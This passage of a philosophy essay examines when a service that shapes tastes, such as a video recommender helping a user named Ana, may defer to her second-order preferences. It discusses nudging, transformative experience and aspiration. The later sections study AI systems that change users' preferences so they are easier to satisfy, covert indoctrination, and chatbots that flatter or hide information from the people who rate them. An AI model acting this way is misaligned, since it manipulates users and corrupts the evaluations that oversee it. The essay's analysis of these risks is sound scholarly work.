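Bratman holds that an attitude's authority comes from its role in a person's life. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he starts from three facts about adults: they reflect on their motives, make plans, and see themselves as lasting through time. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), he says that attitudes show where a person stands largely when they organise her thought and action over time. He connects this to the view, which goes back to John Locke, that someone remains the same person through psychological connections between her earlier and later selves. Plans create such connections and need no further plan to endorse them, so the regress does not start.

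Bratman's example is someone who likes wine but wants to work after dinner. She generally prefers one glass to two, but halfway through dinner she prefers two, just this once. Bratman thinks her policy of having one glass has the better claim to show where she stands, because it guides many evenings and the new preference guides only this one. Ana could have a policy of watching one quarrel clip and then a documentary. If she asks for a second clip at eleven, the service could remind her of the policy, or make her wait until the next day to change it, as the phone-limit tool did.

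Bratman sees a danger in "policy worship", which is following a policy merely because it is the policy. He thinks what a person values at the moment should normally override her earlier plan. The wine drinker's case is different because she knows she would regret drinking the second glass and would be glad if she refused it.

Regret is a bad guide for Ana, however. Someone anxious about self-improvement may regret every evening she spends enjoying herself. Ana may also have organised her life around that anxiety for ten years, with early alarms and lists of worthy books, and never around her wish to be calmer. If a preference got its authority only from organising a life, her anxiety would have more authority than her wish to be rid of it.

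Bratman can reply that people have policies about reasons as well as about actions. In his view, to value something is to have a policy of treating it as a justification when deciding what to do. Ana could adopt a policy of counting curiosity as a reason to watch a documentary, and of not counting the thought that other people are ahead of her. The service could help her keep to it by recommending films because she has asked about their subjects, and never because successful people watch them. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, notes that such higher-order policies should be consistent. Ana would therefore have a reason to drop habits that conflict with her policy. But if she only wishes she were calmer, Bratman's account gives the service little to act on. It could invite her to turn the wish into a policy, but it would then be helping to create the preference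 it meant to follow.

### Preferences that support each other

Coherence accounts drop the assumption that authority runs only from higher-order preferences to lower-order ones. In "A Coherence Theory of Autonomy" (1993), Laura Ekstrom holds that a preference is a person's own when it fits with her other preferences and with what she accepts as true. Whittingham, in a thesis at University College London, criticises theories that put privileged parts of the self in control, and outlines a "horizontal" alternative. Friedman also thought that lower-level motives can give someone grounds to revise her higher-level principles. A second-order preference can therefore get support from tastes and beliefs as well as from a third-order preference, so justifying it need not require an endless series of higher-order preferences.

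*Learning (meta-)preferences*, a forum post about how an AI might infer what people want, gives the example of the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry. When the waitress comes back and says there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would like to avoid choosing like this. They have a second-order preference that their choice between two things should not depend on a third thing they don't choose.

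Suppose a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to seem greedy. If the slices weigh 100, 120 and 150 grams, he takes the 120, but if someone has already eaten the 150, he takes the 100. His choice between the two smaller slices depends on whether the largest is available, even though he wouldn't take it, so he breaks the rule against choosing like Morgenbesser. Yet there is nothing wrong with his choice, and on reflection he would probably make an exception to the rule.

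The post describes this as a third-order preference siding with the ordinary choice against the second-order rule. But the guest seems to have changed his mind about the rule because the choice was plainly reasonable. His third-order preference records that conclusion but doesn't explain it. The example therefore fits a coherence account at least as well as a hierarchical one. So does Huckleberry Finn's case. His affection for Jim fits everything he has seen of Jim on the river, and that affection could have led him to revise the principle that condemned it.

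The usual objection is that a set of preferences can be coherent and still be bad. Ana's early alarms, reading lists and wish to like documentaries all fit together, but her wish to be less anxious does not fit with them. A service that ranked her wishes only by how well they fit together might treat her wish to relax as the one to give up.

Counting is a crude way to measure support, though, because several attitudes may share one source, as when six newspapers copy the same rumour. If Ana's alarms and reading lists all come from one fear of falling behind, they add little to each other's authority. Her wish to relax may have more independent support if she sleeps badly, snaps at her friends when she feels behind, and remembers enjoying films more when nobody was keeping score. The account can count any of this as support only if it gives some of her attitudes a little authority before anything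 else has confirmed them. That concedes something to the critic, but less than giving one preference the final say would, because Ana could still revise any of her attitudes.

On this account, the service should look for a change that fits most of what she cares about, including her tastes. It could suggest a documentary about a feud between neighbours and ask afterwards whether she enjoyed it, without recording that she finished it. If she did enjoy it, that would support her wish to like documentaries. But the service would need to know a great deal about her to judge how all her attitudes fit together, and it could easily give too much weight to whatever is easiest to measure. It would do better to point out a conflict and let her resolve it.

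### Running out of preferences

In practice, a system that shapes tastes will run out of preferences to consult after a few levels. Ana has a firm taste, a fairly clear wish about that taste and a vague reservation about the wish. If asked whether she was glad to have the reservation, she might say "I suppose so", and she probably wouldn't understand a question about the next level.

The number of possible preferences also grows with each order, much faster than anyone's opinions do. There are six ways to rank three kinds of programme. A complete second-order preference ranks those six rankings, which allows 720 possibilities. A complete third-order preference ranks those 720, and the number of ways to do that has 1,747 digits.

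*Learning (meta-)preferences* stops at the fourth order, partly because an unlimited series might never settle on an answer. In theory this limit is as arbitrary as the one Watson criticised, but it probably does little harm because few people have fifth-order preferences.

The post makes a riskier assumption that higher-order preferences always take precedence over lower ones. In its example, someone wants to stop procrastinating, but their third-order preference for imagination overrules part of that wish. The post admits that weighing the two might be better, but says it isn't clear how. If the higher preference always wins, a passing remark by Ana about being too hard on herself could cancel a wish she has had for years. People have often thought least about their highest-order preferences, so the rule tends to give the most weight to the weakest evidence of what they want.

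The service will also have trouble interpreting Ana's silence. She may not object to her wish because she has considered it and is content, or because nobody has asked her. Frankfurt's satisfaction looks the same from outside in both cases. Asking her may create an opinion, as the feed interviews may have done, so the service should treat her first answer as provisional.

None of this gives the managers a reason to go back to relying on clicks. If the regress argument were sound, Ana's wish to like documentaries would have no authority, but neither would her taste for quarrels or the managers' preference for longer viewing. The managers still have to put something at the top of her screen, and her wish, with its reservation, is a better reason for choosing a film than the fact that she once clicked on something else.

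## Which judgement counts, the one before the change or the one after?

Ana currently wants to like documentaries. If the service helps her for a year, her tastes will have changed, and she may judge that year differently than she would now. So even a service that is completely open about its methods has to decide which of her judgements to follow.

People's earlier and later judgements often conflict. A child who dreads piano lessons may be thankful for them at thirty, and someone who longs to be a lawyer may hate the job. Ana's case is odder because she would probably be content either way. She would be glad if she came to love documentaries, but if she kept watching quarrel clips, her wish to change might fade and she would be happy enough with those.

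### Better off, as judged by themselves

A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people without removing any option or making it much harder to choose, such as listing apples above chocolate on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in 2008, held that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The philosopher Richard Pettigrew sets out their test in *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on Cardiff University's Open for Debate blog. Under this test, a government may nudge someone if she would assent to it afterwards, given plenty of time to reflect, all the relevant information and no biases or muddled thinking.

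Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, divides cases of nudging into three groups. In one, people already have a clear aim. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. In another, people lack self-control. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and he quits after the government puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Luke and Ted approve of these nudges both before and after.

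In the third group, people would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge changes what they like. Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches at her employer's cafeteria. When the employer moves the salads and fruit to the front, she starts choosing those and enjoys them just as much. Mary prefers whichever health plan she gets by default, whether it is cheap with limited cover or expensive with better cover, so she will think she is better off either way. Sunstein concludes that choosing between the two plans requires some direct inquiry into Mary's welfare, or a look at what informed people pick when they choose for themselves. He still finds the test useful because it rules out anything that people would dislike afterwards. The new cafeteria layout would fail if Gretchen hated the salads.

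Ana is like Ted beforehand, since she wants to change, and like Mary afterwards, since she would be content with either result. If only the later judgement counts, her wish to change is ignored, and the service would pass the test even if it left her happy with quarrel clips.

The problem is more serious for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, these teach a person what something is like, which she could not have known without going through it, and also change some of her core preferences or goals. Paul's main example is having a child. Learning to like documentaries is a much smaller change, but it also alters the standard by which Ana will judge the result.

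Paul and Sunstein objected that the test fails when an intervention changes the values people judge by. In the more recent *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), they call the test indeterminate for such decisions, because people might be happy with their choices either way. They think looking at welfare directly may settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

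Indeterminacy describes Mary's case well, because she had no view about health plans before somebody enrolled her in one. But some people have a clear view beforehand and the opposite view later. For them, the test gives a definite answer that may be wrong.

### Two prospective parents

In a case we can call Happy Parent, Pettigrew imagines that he is fairly keen to stay child-free and that the government nudges him into adopting a child. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. Pettigrew still thinks the government has clearly overstepped, because it was supposed to help him achieve his own goals and instead gave him new ones.

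A later judgement can deserve more trust than an earlier one. Sunstein describes a man who likes talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings stop him, and who then can't imagine why anyone would do it. He has learned about a danger, and his old preference depended on not taking it seriously. The adoptive father may have learned something too, but mainly he has come to love a child, and his old preference wasn't based on a mistake about that child.

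One response is to require the person's approval both before and after. This rules out the nudge in Happy Parent, because the man would have refused it beforehand. But Pettigrew and Krister Bykvist have each described a case that defeats this version too. In this case, which I'll call Unhappy Parent, a woman values both lives highly and slightly prefers parenthood. If she stays child-free, her values won't change. If she has a child, she will value parenthood far less than she does now, but she will value the child-free life even less than that. She therefore prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards it passes both tests, even though it leads her into a life she will value very little once she is living it.

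Something similar could happen with tastes. Suppose a man who enjoys cheap wine takes a tasting course. He learns to notice the faults in every bottle he can afford, and enjoys his evening glass much less. He still wouldn't go back, because he now thinks his old enjoyment was ignorant. He wanted the course beforehand and approves of it afterwards, but he has lost a pleasure and gained very little.

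Asking for approval reveals only which life a person ranks higher at each time, and in Unhappy Parent the trouble is how little she values the life she ends up with. Pettigrew's remedy, in a 2023 article with the same title as his post, is to add up how much her present and future selves value each life, giving each self a weight. He had developed this method for people making big decisions of their own. Suppose the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter, and suppose the two people value their options as follows:

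| | Value now | Value once living that life | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Happy Parent:** have a child | 8 | 128 | 38 |
| **Happy Parent:** stay child-free | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Unhappy Parent:** have a child | 124 | 24 | 99 |
| **Unhappy Parent:** stay child-free | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The totals for having a child are

¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 6 + 32 = 38,

¾ × 124 + ¼ × 24 = 93 + 6 = 99.

Once she is a parent, the woman in the second case might value the child-free life at only 10, which is why she would still approve of the nudge. That 10 does not enter the calculation because she would hold this low opinion only as a disappointed parent. If she stays child-free, she goes on valuing her life at 120.

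The weighted sum therefore blocks the nudge in Unhappy Parent, by 120 to 99. But it permits the nudge that made the original test look wrong, the one in Happy Parent, by 38 to 12.

Perhaps we should accept this, since 38 is much more than 12. People who save for retirement already give some weight to what they will want later. If the man in Happy Parent ought to count his future love for a child when he decides, then a nudge based partly on that love only helps him decide well.

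Most people would probably still object to the government's part in it. Giving the present self more weight doesn't remove the objection, because no single weight blocks the nudge in both cases. With these numbers, the present self would need about 97% of the weight to block the nudge in Happy Parent, but if it has more than 96%, the nudge in Unhappy Parent goes through.

The sum measures how good a life is by the standards of the person living it, but it doesn't determine who may steer her into that life. My aunt may be right that I would be happier married to someone she has picked, but that does not entitle her to arrange the marriage. A better rule would be that a shaper should not change someone's values in a way she would refuse beforehand, and should use something like Pettigrew's sum to choose among the changes she would accept. This blocks the nudge in Happy Parent because the man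 would refuse it, and the one in Unhappy Parent because it leads to the lower total.

Under this rule, some people will refuse changes they would have been very glad of. But if the influence is open, an adoption agency can tell the man how other reluctant parents felt five years later, and he can change his mind. The rule also suits adults better than children, who can't yet give or refuse permission for most of what shapes them.

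### How much should a later self count?

A government using the weighted sum would need to know the weights, and people differ in how much they care about their later selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He expects that wealth may destroy his ideals, and he asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if it does. He would presumably give that later self no weight, while someone who expects her judgement to improve with age might give her later self most of the weight.

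Sometimes the exact weights don't matter. In Happy Parent, having a child comes out ahead unless the present self has nearly all the weight, so officials could be confident of the total without asking the people affected. In closer cases the weights do matter. Suppose a job abroad is worth 40 to someone now and would be worth 80 to her once she had settled there, while staying at home is worth 60 throughout. The job comes out ahead only if she gives her present self less than half the weight. A policy that nudged everybody towards jobs abroad would be right for some people and wrong for others, but a service that deals with users individually could ask each of them how much weight to give their present self.

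A harder problem is that many people have no settled view of how much weight their selves at different ages should get. If someone has never considered how much her sixty-year-old self should count, officials can't discover the answer by research. If they choose the weights for her, in close cases they also choose the outcome. Instead, they could act only when one option is best under every weighting she might reasonably adopt, and otherwise explain the choice and leave it to her.

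Values held at different times are difficult to compare. Paul objected in 2022 that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, and that it assumes their values can be measured on one scale. Pettigrew has tried to match the scales, but it is still an open question whether any such comparison succeeds. The choice of scale can change the verdict. A new parent might use larger numbers for everything, so that what he calls 128 is worth only 20 on his old scale. The total for having a child would then be ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 20 = 11, which is less than 12.

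The same difficulty arises when a service compares ratings. Ana may give a film nine out of ten this year and a clip the same rating next year, but if she has become harder to please in between, the second nine is higher praise than the first.

### Being glad afterwards

Later approval may not even be good evidence. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, compares two cases. In the first, she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should, which seems sensible. In the second, a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby can predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it, but it would be a mistake for her to conclude that she should go ahead.

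Harman traces such reasoning to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the facts. A similar principle about beliefs is more plausible. If I know that I will believe something tomorrow on better evidence, I may as well believe it today, since beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth will be the same tomorrow.

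Harman argues that what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love. At thirty, the mother can reasonably prefer the life in which her child exists, even if she admits that things would have gone better had she waited. At fourteen she does not yet have this reason, because she has no child to love.

The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would love whatever child she had later. Harman thinks she could still choose wrongly, because her life would go much better if she waited. Nor should people simply choose whatever will make them more glad. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. If she has a fifth child, she and the other four will be considerably worse off, but she will be intensely glad that the child exists. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent.

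This is a problem for the weighted sum too. The 128 in Happy Parent might measure how good the man's life has become, or how unbearable he finds the thought of losing his child. Pettigrew's method should count only the first. A survey asking parents whether they were glad would mix the two.

Ana is unlikely to love documentaries as she would love a child, but Harman lists other facts that undermine this kind of reasoning. One is that a person is glad because she can't identify with who she would otherwise have been. People who acquire a new taste are often in this position. A year from now, Ana might shudder at the evenings she once spent on disputes about parking spaces, but that would be little evidence of whether those evenings were bad for her.

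The service could ask people who have already changed. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rationally rely on what others tell her about the value of the experience. She also considers the objection that parents' gladness about their own children makes them unreliable witnesses. For tastes, one precaution is to ask specific questions. Nearly all documentary lovers will say they are glad to love documentaries, so Ana would learn more from hearing how long they took to stop feeling bored, what they gave up, and whether they still enjoy anything silly.

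Deciding for somebody else raises a further problem, because their later approval may not justify the decision. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) discusses an old clown from the Fratellini family who reportedly told French television viewers that he blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child, so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but it would not have justified what he did. Howard suspects that such gratitude may only be a way of coping with the few options the injury left.

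Harman thinks future gladness about a choice is usually some evidence in favour of it, unless something undermines that evidence. Howard thinks this gladness is no evidence until we also know how the person would feel about the alternatives. Howard proposes that a parent's decision is justified if the child would reasonably be glad of it and reasonably regret the opposite decision. If the child would reasonably be glad either way, the parent has to decide on other grounds.

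Howard's condition seems right for Ana, whose equal contentment with either taste gives the service no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Reaching for a taste

If Ana's later approval does little to settle the question, the service might rely on her present wish instead. But she barely knows what she is wishing for, because she gives up on most documentaries after ten minutes.

The philosopher Agnes Callard writes about people in this position in *Aspiration* (2018), a book about working to care about something new. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells her example of two students in a music appreciation class. One, whom he names Brad, wants a good grade and doesn't mind whether he learns to appreciate music. The other, Jane, also wants a good grade, but she would reject any way of getting one that didn't help her come to value music for its own sake. She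 doesn't yet value it that way. She can't explain to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to sit through a symphony.

Jane's reason for listening is puzzling. In an interview with Tyler Cowen, excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), Callard pointed out that the value of classical music is an odd reason to give, because someone who needs the class presumably doesn't see that value yet. But if Jane's reason were only the grade or the chocolate, she would be no different from Brad. Callard's chapter *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) introduces a new kind of reason to explain why Jane listens. A proleptic reason has one side that appeals to the person Jane is now, such as the chocolate, and another that reflects the person she is trying to become. Jane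 knows that her appreciation of music is defective, and she acts to improve it.

Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it. At first he ran for the fresh air, the challenge and the chance to clear his head. As running became easier, he noticed more in it to like, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. His reasons for running changed, but he had ordinary ones at every stage. He also points out that people rarely understand their goals fully. Jane can say that music seems valuable to her, or that people she respects value it, and this is enough to make sense of her taking the class.

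A shaper does not have to settle this dispute, because Callard and Katsafanas agree on the point that matters for deference, which is that someone can sensibly work towards a taste before she fully understands its value.

Aspiration is the best case for following a second-order preference about a future taste, because the earlier and later judgements conflict much less. Jane, unlike the man in Happy Parent, wants the values she will come to have. She already suspects that a person who understood music would judge it better than she can, and she is trying to become that person. A teacher who helps her follows her present wish and also enables her to judge the matter for herself.

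Jane claims only that there seems to be something in string quartets worth finding out about, and a little experience can support that claim. Her inexperience would be a stronger reason to doubt her if she claimed to know that she would love them.

Aspiration may justify active help as well as a veto. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, Callard calls aspirants "characteristically needy people" because they can see that their own idea of the value is insufficient. They need teachers, coaches and other helpers. A music teacher who only refrained from manipulating Jane would not be doing her job. The video service has not agreed to be Ana's teacher, but if it offers to help people develop new tastes, it has to do more than leave her alone.

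The same neediness makes aspirants easy to exploit. A cult leader can tell a recruit that she will understand the value of obedience only after years of practising it, which is hard to refute in advance. Jane is safer because she can get advice from people outside the class, leave at any time, and notice whether the music is starting to mean anything to her. A service that helps aspirants should give them similar protection.

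Education can also start before the student wants to change. Yacek (2022) builds on Callard's work to describe teaching that awakens aspiration as well as fostering it. The student first gets an inkling that some activity, perhaps one they had overlooked or dismissed, has value. A teacher might reasonably try to give such an inkling to Ana's neighbour, who has never wondered about his taste for quarrels. But she would be relying on her own view of what is worth his attention, since he has no wish to change that could guide her.

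### Content either way

The service could find out whether Ana is an aspirant by asking whether she would be satisfied with a trick that got her to finish every documentary without enjoying any of them. If she would, she is like Brad and probably wants the reputation or sense of achievement. If she would feel that the trick missed the point, she is more like Jane.

Suppose she is like Jane. Suppose also that a year from now she would rate her evenings nine out of ten with either taste, but that today she values becoming a documentary lover at 8 and staying as she is at 5. With the same weights as before, the totals are

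documentaries: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 9 = 8.25,

quarrel clips: ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 9 = 6.

Ana's later ratings are equal, so the only difference is in what she wants now. Documentaries score higher as long as her present preference gets some weight, so the service doesn't need to know her exact weights, or choose them for her if she has none. When someone would be equally content with either taste, her present preference about which to have is enough to decide between them.

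This calculation leaves out the months in between, when she will be bored some of the time. Suppose her present self gets half the weight, and the learner and the later Ana get a quarter each. If she rates the evenings spent learning at 3, both options come to 7:

documentaries: ½ × 8 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 9 = 7,

quarrel clips: ½ × 5 + ¼ × 9 + ¼ × 9 = 7.

If the service chose films better suited to a beginner and Ana rated those evenings at 5, documentaries would come out half a point ahead. So whether she should want the service to teach her can depend on how well it does so.

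It might also predict that she could end up worse off, like the wine drinker, too aware of how producers stage quarrels to enjoy them and still bored by glaciers. The service should tell her about this risk and let her decide whether to take it.

Ana can try documentaries for a month, which no one can do with parenthood, so the service doesn't have to choose once and for all between her judgement today and her judgement next year. It can ask her along the way. Thomason notes in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, that people change their values gradually and unevenly, and that no single decision completes the change. Ana asked for help acquiring a taste without asking anyone to hold her to it, so if she says after six weeks that she has given documentaries a fair try and wants her clips back, the service should stop.

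Even if the service often asks Ana whether to go on, her tastes can drift a long way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that love can change a person greatly through steps that are each too small to transform her, and tastes can change in the same way. Ana might approve every monthly change and end up with tastes she would have rejected at the start, perhaps watching nothing but documentaries about murder. The service could reduce this risk by keeping a note, in her own words, of why she wanted to change, and showing it to her each time it asks. She might decide that her old reasons were naive, but she would at least know that she was abandoning them.

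## What if the system shapes the second-order preferences as well?

Ana's note about why she wanted to change would be a poor safeguard if the service had influenced what she wrote in it. A service that can make her fonder of quarrels can probably also affect which tastes she wants to have. If it showed her clips mocking people who watch films about glaciers for a few months, she might stop wanting to be one of those people. It could then keep showing her quarrels with her approval.

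This is the malleability problem:

1. Deference allows a shaper to change a person's tastes only in ways that her second-order preferences approve.
2. The shaper can also change her second-order preferences.
3. So if she disapproves of a change that would suit the shaper, it can first change her mind and then make the change.
4. By then she approves, so the shaper has complied.

Ashton and Franklin, who want recommender systems to follow second-order preferences, acknowledge that a system could set out to change those preferences and thereby "legitimately" change people's tastes, and that nobody knows how easy this would be. They also think second-order preferences are more stable than tastes. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without affecting her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change both. Such stability probably protects Ana from a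 week of mocking clips, but less so from a service she uses every night for ten years.

Ana objects to the service steering her without telling her, and her objection isn't limited to her tastes. If the service secretly tries to change her wish to like documentaries, it goes against a preference she has now. So a service that defers to her also needs her approval to change her second-order preferences, which blocks the third step. But this stricter rule doesn't help her neighbour, who has no view about how others may influence him, or anyone whose views the service shaped before it started asking. Looking for a third-order preference to settle the matter would restart the regress of levels.

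A shaper can also produce approval without planning to. Governments often defend anti-smoking policies by pointing out that most smokers regret having started. Kniess replies that taxes and stigma probably explain part of this regret, so governments may be appealing to preferences they helped to create. Suppose that forty years ago 40 out of 100 smokers regretted having started, and now 70 do. Of the additional 30, perhaps ten have learned about the risks, ten can no longer afford cigarettes, and ten are ashamed to be seen smoking. The government told the first ten about a danger that existed anyway, so it can reasonably cite their regret. But the second ten have regrets because the government taxed cigarettes, and they would stop having them if it abolished the tax. The third ten are harder to judge, because their shame might outlast the campaign that caused it.

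### Three policies, two sets of scores

Suppose Ana thinks slow experimental films are pretentious and hopes she never comes to like them. The service is considering three policies for the next year. Under policy A, it leaves her ideas about good taste alone and recommends things she already approves of. Under policy B, it keeps showing her experimental films alongside people she admires and hides every unfavourable comment, until she believes any serious person ought to love these films. Under policy C, it offers her a course on how directors make these films and why critics disagree about them, and she gradually comes to the same belief.

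We can score each policy by her standards, meaning the second-order preferences by which she judges her own tastes:

| | Her standards at the start | Her standards a year later |
|---|---|---|
| **A:** leaves her standards alone | 6 | 6 |
| **B:** indoctrinates her | 2 | 9 |
| **C:** teaches her | 2 | 9 |

Her later standards recommend B and C equally, and her earlier standards forbid both. Combining the scores, as Pettigrew does, doesn't help. If her earlier standards get a weight of w, then B and C each total

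2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w.

This is more than 6 if w is below 3/7, or about 43%. So the weight can determine whether teaching scores higher than leaving her alone, but whenever it does, so does indoctrination, by the same margin.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a more general version of this argument. They extend a standard model of step-by-step decisions so that a person's way of scoring a system's actions, called her reward function, can change, and so that the system can change it. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first scores each exposure at −100 and each step without one at 10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposures at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If we score each step by the view he holds at the time, three exposures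 are worth

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

while doing nothing three times is worth only 30. A system that maximises this total over three or more steps will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but it gives her energy, and once she has energy she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would think the system wrongs Bob but the trainer may be helping Diana, yet a rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

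The obvious reply is to add to the model whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends on an incomplete model, but they doubt that anyone could include everything relevant. In Ana's case, one could also ask her to score the methods, and at the start she might give B a 1 and C a 5. Her later scores would be less useful, because a year of policy B might also teach her not to mind hidden steering.

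### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give to a system that can influence people. Their reward functions reflect a person's beliefs and moods as well as her preferences, so "standards" in this table is a simplification:

| Objective | How it judges what the system does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the standards the person has at each moment | The system gains by giving her standards that are easier to satisfy |
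| Final reward | By the standards she ends up with | Her original objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | By the standards she starts with | The system may stop her from changing her mind, or lead her into a life she comes to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | By the standards she would have had without the system | The system has no reason to help her improve on those standards, and may still influence her badly |
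| Constrained real-time reward | By her standards at each moment, but they must develop as they would have without the system | The system may have almost nothing left to do |
| Myopic reward | By her present standards, looking one step ahead | Some bad influence pays off at once, as clickbait does, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of standards chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may even lead her away from it |
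| ParetoUD | The system must do at least as well as inaction by every set of standards she could come to have | Inaction may be the only thing that qualifies |

Some of these objectives resemble common practice. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period roughly follow the first, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare answers they have just read, which Carroll and colleagues liken to final reward. A chatbot trained this way can do well by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

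They propose ParetoUD, which does not require deciding which influence is legitimate. It considers only policies that every possible version of the person would accept over inaction, and selects one where no other policy in that set would be better for one version without being worse for another. For both Bob and Diana, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. If policy A counts as doing nothing for Ana, ParetoUD also rules out teaching her about experimental films, because by her earlier standards A scores 6 and the course only 2. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that such a rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations.

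The rule can also be too permissive. Suppose Ana had no opinion about experimental films at the start and would have scored all three policies at 6. B and C would both pass if no other set of standards she might come to hold ranked either of them below A. ParetoUD protects her from indoctrination only if at least one of her possible selves would object to it.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between being so cautious that the system may do very little and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. The researchers are still fairly optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of how to do it.

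### Standards from outside the service's influence

The simplest remedy is to keep using the standards Ana had at the start. The service then can't benefit from changing her standards, because it is still judged by the old ones. But if she has used the service since she was six, it has partly shaped the standards she holds at thirty, and freezing them then would make its earlier influence permanent.

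Carroll and colleagues describe a similar result for Bob. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the system will keep him one. If he later happens to stop believing the conspiracy theories, it will try to change him back. Asking him again every year may not help, because he may repeat the view the system has maintained. Their other example is Charlie, who approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

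So perhaps the service should use the standards Ana would have had without it. Estimating these raises the same difficulties as estimating untouched tastes, and they may also be poor standards. A child who never went to school might see no point in reading novels, and by that standard a school's literature lessons would be a waste of time.

A third option is to count only those of Ana's actual standards that the service did not cause. This wouldn't require anyone to imagine a different Ana, but most standards have several causes. Suppose she wants to like documentaries because the service once showed her a good one and her sister then talked about it all evening. If this wish doesn't count because the service helped cause it, the service can't help her with it. By the same rule, a music teacher who got a pupil interested in music would have to ignore the pupil's request for more lessons.

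This idea works better as a rule about evidence. Approval that a shaper produced proves as little as Ana's ratings did, so the shaper should look for people it has not influenced. A government could find a country where cigarettes are cheap and nobody disapproves of smoking, and ask how many smokers there regret it. The service could ask people who have seen experimental films elsewhere whether the films are worth the effort. Other shapers will have influenced these people, but at least they are not all repeating what this one taught them.

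### A history she could accept

Policies B and C leave Ana with the same standards, but she acquires them in different ways. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) argues that such differences determine whether a desire is a person's own. He objects to coherence accounts on the grounds that someone could be conditioned until all her desires fit together, and might then live her whole life by her conditioners' directives without any inner conflict. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) regards this attention to history as a crucial advance on the theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin.

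Christman's test, which Aylsworth applied to the smoker and the newsreader, separates B from C if we apply it to Ana as she was in the first week. She disliked hidden steering, so she would have resisted B if she had noticed it. She would probably not have resisted C, an open course that she could leave, even though she didn't expect to agree with it.

The test is less reliable when the process is slow. Suppose the service spends six months making Ana relaxed about hidden steering, and only then starts steering her towards experimental films. If someone explains the second stage to her, she doesn't mind. Christman criticises a similar theory for this kind of problem, because conditioning might be strong enough that a person endorses her desires even after learning where they came from. He relies on his conditions about reflection to exclude such cases. Mele (1993) reports in *History and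 Personal Autonomy* that Christman later said in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well as while the desire was developing.

But Ana may satisfy all of these conditions. She can think about her history for as long as she likes, and she isn't deceiving herself. Christman's minimal rationality mainly requires that her beliefs not obviously contradict each other and that her preferences be consistent, and effective indoctrination can leave a person consistent. Christman deliberately doesn't require objectively good reasons for her desire, since autonomy would then no longer depend on her own judgement. If we add that requirement, whoever applies the test has to decide whether experimental films are worth loving. So we should ask whether she would have accepted the first stage at the time, when she still minded hidden steering.

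Alfred Mele's cases of implanted values illustrate why it matters how a person came to have their values. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Beth is a philosopher who enjoys many things besides philosophy. Her dean wants her to be as productive as her colleague Ann, who lives for her work, so he has brainwashers give Beth values like Ann's without Beth's knowledge. Afterwards, Beth is just as devoted to her work. Frankfurt held that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits with the rest of his mind, how he came to have it makes no difference to his moral responsibility. Yet most people would think that Ann's devotion is her own in a way that Beth's is not.

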